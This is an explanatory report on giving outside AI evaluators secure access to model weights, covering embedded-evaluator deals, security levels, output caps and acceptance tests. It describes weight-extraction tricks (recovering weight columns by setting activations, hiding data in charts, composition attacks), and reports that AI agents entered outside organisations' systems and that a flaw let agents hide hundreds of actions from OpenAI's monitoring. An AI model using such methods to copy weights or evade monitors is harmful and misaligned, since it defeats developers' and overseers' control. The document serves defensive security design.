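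Developers hesitate to share model weights partly because recipients could leak them. In January 2024, a 70-billion-parameter model leaked from the French developer Mistral, which had reportedly shared the whole file with a few other companies. Meta planned to release its LLaMA model slowly to researchers and partners, but the model appeared on the forum 4chan a week after the announcement. An auditor who received a model's weights could leak them in the same way, though neither of these leaks came from an audit.

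### What embedded evaluators can reach

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The company therefore shows the material to outsiders, who publish their conclusions.

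The table below lists the main arrangements. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* covers the pilot in the first row, and its *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* covers the arrangement in the second. The other rows come from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

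| Evaluator and developer | People and time | What they can use | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, from July 2026 | One researcher each, three weeks | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | On site, with an escort |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people | Roughly the systems that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Company office space and hardware |
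| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Within OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six weeks | Selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | On site |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Not announced | Answers and records from one large training run | OpenAI's protocols call for a secure on-site environment |
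| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Not announced | The internal workings of models, studied with Goodfire's software | At OpenAI |

These evaluators mostly work on the developer's premises. In the July pilot, they used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises". UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR's team at Anthropic has company laptops, but does not mention whether the team may take them home.

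Much of this work does not require the weights file either. METR will sample checkpoints at OpenAI, which means collecting answers from saved copies of a model. Anthropic withholds its model architecture, or how the model's parts fit together. Anyone who can open a weights file can usually work out the number and size of the layers, so METR presumably has no direct access to Anthropic's weights. Goodfire's work is probably closest to what an interpretability researcher needs, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that nobody has defined Goodfire's "deep access".

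Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the access is nothing like an employee's, partly because the projects are short.

A remote session could give evaluators more time. Mother Jones reports that outside researchers who investigated a July 2026 security incident at OpenAI first got two days on site and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An academic who teaches every week may not be able to move to a developer's office.

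### Proposals for keeping the weights in place

The SL1 to SL5 scale comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND also recommended that developers keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access, harden the interfaces through which everyone else uses the model, and set up programmes to detect dishonest insiders. Giving an outside researcher an account on a machine that stores the weights would increase the number of people with access, so a developer who follows this advice would give her a restricted interface instead.

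Volkov and colleagues propose letting auditors run any analysis they like on the model, but only in a secure reading room based on the facilities where governments handle secret documents. Visitors hand over their phones, guards protect the building, and staff search the room for devices left behind. The walls block sound and radio signals, and auditors cannot carry a disk out.

They suggest building such rooms in universities and cities with many AI developers, or borrowing rooms that universities already have. This would help academics who lack the computers to run a large model. The proposal is an opinion piece, and it does not establish whether working in such a room would cut an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten.

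Their milder alternative is a locked-down audit laptop. It has no USB ports and no printer or video output, and its minimal operating system only identifies the user and connects her to the developer's research system. Volkov and colleagues say this limits her to "human-bandwidth" access through the screen and keyboard. But a camera can record a screen much faster than a person can read it, and a program on the developer's side could draw the weights as patterns of pixels. The laptop therefore protects the weights only if the remote desktop cannot read them.

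A conventional data centre gives users more freedom than any of these designs. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, divides a data centre into zones for computing, storage, management and access. It models the AI data centre on supercomputing centres, where the access zone checks logins and offers command lines, web portals and data transfer. A researcher who can use all of these with access to a model's weights has several ways to copy the weights out.

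Thiergart and colleagues, who drafted the SL5 standard, rule out most of that freedom. Only code that has passed tests and carries a digital signature may run in a weight enclave. Interactive coding, in which a researcher types a command and immediately sees the result, has to happen outside the enclaves. The SL5 network around the enclaves has no connection to any outside network.

Every computer with access to that network must also be inside a Red Zone, a windowless, shielded area with guarded entrances and no wireless devices. A developer may have Red Zones in several cities, so a researcher need not work in the same building as the weights. But she could not work from home or an ordinary university office. Unless she held the highest of the draft's five clearances, someone who did would have to accompany her at all times.

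RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 data centers that only run finished models. They use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, and strict divisions between parts of the system. RAND believes developers can build them with proven technology and recommends them for national security and emergency response. It acknowledges that fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many other uses. They would be of little use to interpretability researchers, who write new code for most experiments.

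### What differs when the secret is a model

The researcher with the 5,000 patient records also runs her own code on confidential data, but her script needs only one computer, and an output checker can read the table it produces. A large model runs on many specialised chips called AI accelerators, and a researcher's code may have to control all of them.

For example, the 1,050 GB of weights in the 1.05-trillion-parameter model from the earlier calculations need six accelerators with 192 GB of memory each. The chips constantly exchange data, so an attacker could try to read it in any chip's memory, on the connections between chips, or on the ordinary computers that manage them. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that decrypt data only internally and hide it from those computers. They report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for part of this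 protection, and that manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks.

A developer might try to protect the weights by letting the researcher see only activations, the numbers a model computes between the prompt and the reply. This doesn't work if she can also change them, which is a common technique in interpretability research. A typical step in a model multiplies a list of incoming numbers x by a grid of weights W:

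y = Wx.

Suppose she sets the first number in x to 1 and the others to 0. The output y is then exactly the first column of W. She moves the 1 to the second position to get the second column, and so on. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, she gets all 64 million weights in 8,000 short runs, and the file looks like an ordinary recording of activations.

Neither a person nor a program can reliably tell such a file from a legitimate one, because legitimate recordings are also long lists of numbers with no obvious meaning. A rule like the one against small groups in a patient table would not help. But the developer can limit how many numbers leave. The example grid is only about one part in 16,000 of the larger model.

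Thiergart and colleagues describe a related danger that they call a composition attack, in which someone gets data out by combining operations that are individually harmless. They suggest allowing only approved sequences of operations, or only bundles of operations that staff have tested together. Either restriction would reduce a researcher's freedom to try a new method.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction, raise another problem. A researcher may use an agent to write code, or the model she is studying may act as one. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into the systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

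An agent with the researcher's permissions can do anything her account allows, at any hour and much faster than she can. Identity checks don't help, because she did log in. Monitoring may also miss what the agent does. In the July pilot, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring system, and a possible way for coding agents to act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but according to Reuters, the two groups had not verified the fixes.

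### How well each control transfers

The next table rates the usual controls against the four threats, assuming the operator sets them up well and the aim is to stop someone from stealing the weights.

| Control | Does it carry over? | Outsider with a stolen login | Careless researcher | Dishonest researcher | Attacker on the device or gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | Unchanged | Strong | Little effect | Fails | Fails after login |
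| IP allowlist | With a much shorter list | Strong | Little effect | Fails | Keeps most outsiders away from the gateway |
| Managed device | With the developer as its owner | Strong | Strong | Weak | Protects the device only |
| Screen streaming | Only if the desktop cannot read the weights | Weak alone | Strong | Fails alone | Fails alone |
| Clipboard and file blocks | Unchanged on the way out, stricter on the way in | Slows theft | Strong | Slows theft | Slows theft |
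| Airlock | Fails as a check on content, works as a limit on volume | Depends on the limit | Strong | Depends on the limit | Depends on the limit |

MFA carries over best to model weights because it does not depend on what the session contains. A hardware key that meets NIST's AAL3 suits this work, and a handful of researchers need only a few. The developer can also require the key again each time someone submits a program to run on the weights. An agent or intruder in an open session would then need the researcher to press the key's button, though she might do so without checking what the program does.

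An IP allowlist is stronger for model weights than for a national data service, because a developer with one outside team can list a single address, while the service has to accept connections from whole universities. The allowlist does not protect against a researcher who has agreed to help a thief.

Employers usually manage the laptops that connect to a TRE, but the employer of an outside evaluator may be a small organisation with powerful enemies. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026. Other probing of its public systems in May included a failed attempt to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. No sensitive information seems to have leaked. A developer that issues its own terminal does not have to rely on the evaluator's security during the session. However, a real researcher can still operate that terminal for someone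 else, as the hosts of laptop farms did.

Screen streaming works for model weights only if the weights stay in an enclave behind the remote desktop, with the capped link between the desktop and the enclave. A developer cannot let the desktop open the weights the way a trusted research environment (TRE) can let it open a patient table.

The blocks on the clipboard and file transfer should stay, because they stop honest people from making copies and prevent the fastest thefts. The developer also needs to inspect what comes in. Code is the main danger, since a harmful program can read every weight. Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data to wait in a separate staging area until software has screened it, but they admit that no existing method reliably finds harmful content hidden by a skilled attacker.

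The airlock changes more than the other controls. Staff can still read a chart or a two-page summary and notice a trade secret, but they cannot check raw activations, so they should refuse to release raw activations and limit the total volume of output.

A developer that runs an airlock has a conflict of interest that a health service usually lacks, because the results it checks may embarrass it. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction. In the OpenAI pilot, METR and Redwood could not reveal what OpenAI had removed. According to thezvi, Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI request redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. A contract for weight access needs a similar rule so that the developer cannot use the airlock to censor research.

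### A design for two researchers and three months

Suppose two university researchers have a 13-week project to study whether the closed model with 1.05 trillion parameters recognises when someone is testing it. They need to record activations, change some of them and fine-tune a copy of the model. The design described here combines the controls that work best for weights and gives up some convenience to make them affordable. No developer has published this exact design.

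The developer first asks whether the researchers could do their work through an interface. Here they could not, because they want to try new ways of changing activations. The developer then checks both researchers' identities in person, asks about conflicts of interest and signs a contract with an end date. The contract names the two researchers, lists the questions they may study, and states who can refuse to release a result and on what grounds.

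The researchers work in a locked room at their university. A room at the developer's office would be safer, but they could not work there while also teaching. They do not work from home, which would be cheaper, because nobody could check who was at the keyboard. University staff open the room on weekdays, record who enters and keep phones outside. The phone ban does more to protect any design secrets that appear on the screen than to protect the weights.

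The developer brings two terminals and a spare to the room. They are set up like the audit laptops that Volkov and colleagues propose, and each has a device certificate in a security chip. A separate firewall in front of the developer's gateway accepts connections only from the room's address, and this permission expires on the last day of the project. Each researcher logs in with a hardware key and a PIN. The session locks after 15 minutes without activity and ends after 12 hours at most.

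Each researcher then gets a virtual desktop without internet access. It has a small public model, a few accelerators to run it on, and copies of the usual software packages. Researchers can code interactively there because nothing on the desktop is secret except their own results. A coding agent may help them, but it runs under its own account, which cannot submit programs to the enclave.

When a program works on the small model, a researcher submits it for the large one. An engineer at the developer reads, tests and signs it, and the enclave runs only programs with a valid signature. Approval is the slowest step. If each experiment waited two days for approval and depended on the result of the previous one, the team could run only 32 experiments in thirteen weeks (65 working days).

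To avoid this delay, the engineer approves a toolkit during the first week, with programs that record and change activations, fine-tune the model and draw charts. The researchers can then choose new prompts, layers and values without another review. These choices are enough to extract weights column by column, as described above, so the link has to protect the weights.

The enclave has its own accelerators, separate from those that serve customers. It has one route for signed programs and inputs to enter and one for results to leave. The outgoing link carries at most 50 MB a day for both researchers together, or about 500 charts of 100 KB. In 91 days it can carry 4.55 GB:

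| Version of the model | Size | Largest share that could leave in three months |
|---|---|---|
| As stored | 1,050 GB | 0.4% |
| 1 bit per parameter | 131 GB | 3.5% |
| 0.16 bits per parameter | 21 GB | 22% |

The last row assumes the 100-fold compression that Brown and colleagues claim. A developer who takes that claim seriously could halve the allowance.

A hardware limiter that counts bytes can enforce the daily total and still deliver each chart quickly. A serial line running at 4,800 bits a second is a cruder alternative. It cannot carry more than 52 MB a day, even if an attacker controls the computers at both ends, but it takes almost three minutes to deliver a 100 KB chart.

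The developer should merge any private adapter into the main weights before loading the model, because someone could copy a separate 100 MB adapter file out of the enclave in two days. Fine-tuned copies stay in the enclave, and staff delete them at the end.

Files leave the desktops for the outside world through a second airlock. The researchers can release up to 20 MB of charts, short tables and text a week. A member of the developer's staff checks every file for design secrets and has five working days to approve it or explain the objection. If the two sides disagree, an outside referee decides. UK Biobank's experience is a good reason to check files the researchers made themselves as closely as any others.

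Released results then stay on the university's computers, sometimes for months before publication, so the team needs its own rules for them. METR (2026), for instance, sorts such information into six levels of confidentiality and limits who knows what.

### Acceptance tests

The developer should run these tests before it loads the real model. For the tests, staff put a file of random numbers in the enclave, the same size as the model. If a tester gets part of this file out, staff can confirm that it matches the original, and nothing valuable has been lost.

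| What the tester does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Opens the gateway's address from a mobile phone connection | The login page loads |
| Logs in from the room and copies the session token to another computer | The second computer can use the session |
| Connects a USB stick to a terminal, then tries to start it from another disk | The terminal accepts either one |
| Tries to send a harmless file from the desktop by clipboard, print job, web and name lookup | The file or any part of it arrives |
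| Changes one character of a program after the engineer has signed it | The enclave runs the program |
| Takes full control of a machine in the enclave and sends data as fast as possible for 24 hours | A meter outside the link counts more than 50 MB, including headers |
| Searches from the same machine for any other network, including the one staff use for maintenance | Anything answers |
| Tells an AI agent on the desktop to reach the internet and submit its own program | It succeeds, or the logs miss any of its actions |
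| Hides pieces of the random file in charts and uses the full allowance every day | Staff take more than a week to notice |
| Phones the duty engineer at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and reports a theft | The outgoing link is still open 30 minutes later |

Some hidden data will get through in the chart test, but that alone is not a failure. A tester who goes unnoticed for a week can take 350 MB, or 0.03% of the file. The search for other networks deserves the most time, because a forgotten maintenance connection would make the cap useless.

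The design also fails if researchers can't work productively within it. Before the project begins, the two researchers should repeat a published interpretability experiment on the small public model, sending every program through review and every result through both airlocks. If this takes more than two or three days, they will spend much of the 13 weeks waiting, and the developer should hire another reviewer or add to the toolkit.

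During the project, staff should suspend access if a session starts while the door record shows an empty room, or if the outgoing link runs near its limit for three days and no approved experiment explains it. On the last day, they close the accounts and collect the terminals, and then a tester tries to log in with the old keys.

### The security level at which it stops being adequate

On RAND's scale, SL3 protects against criminal gangs and dishonest insiders, and SL4 against ordinary operations by the most capable states. This design is a reasonable attempt at SL3, but it cannot make the weights more secure than they are on the developer's own network. If hundreds of employees can copy the weights from their desks, a thief has no reason to target two researchers at a university.

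This setup stops being adequate at SL4. The gateway is on the internet, and in 2026 attackers exploited flaws in such products for weeks before a fix existed. The allowlist would keep most attackers out, but a state could break into the university's network and attack from the approved address. It would then see everything on the researchers' desktops, but could still take no more than 50 MB a day from the enclave, so it would probably learn design secrets long before it could assemble the weights. A state could also recruit someone at the data centre or tamper with the limiter before delivery, and the session controls do not address either threat.

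To go further, the developer would have to move the terminals to its own guarded offices and replace the internet gateway with a private line. The researchers could then no longer work at their university, and the arrangement would be much like the on-site access that OpenAI gives its assessors.

SL5 is meant to protect against opponents that Thiergart and colleagues compare to 1,000 experts with years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The team hopes to make this level achievable by 2028 or 2029. SL5 would keep the division between a free desktop and a strict enclave, since the team's draft allows experiments with unreviewed code outside the enclaves. Instead of using the university room, the two researchers would have to travel to a Red Zone and work beside a cleared escort, who would log everything they did.
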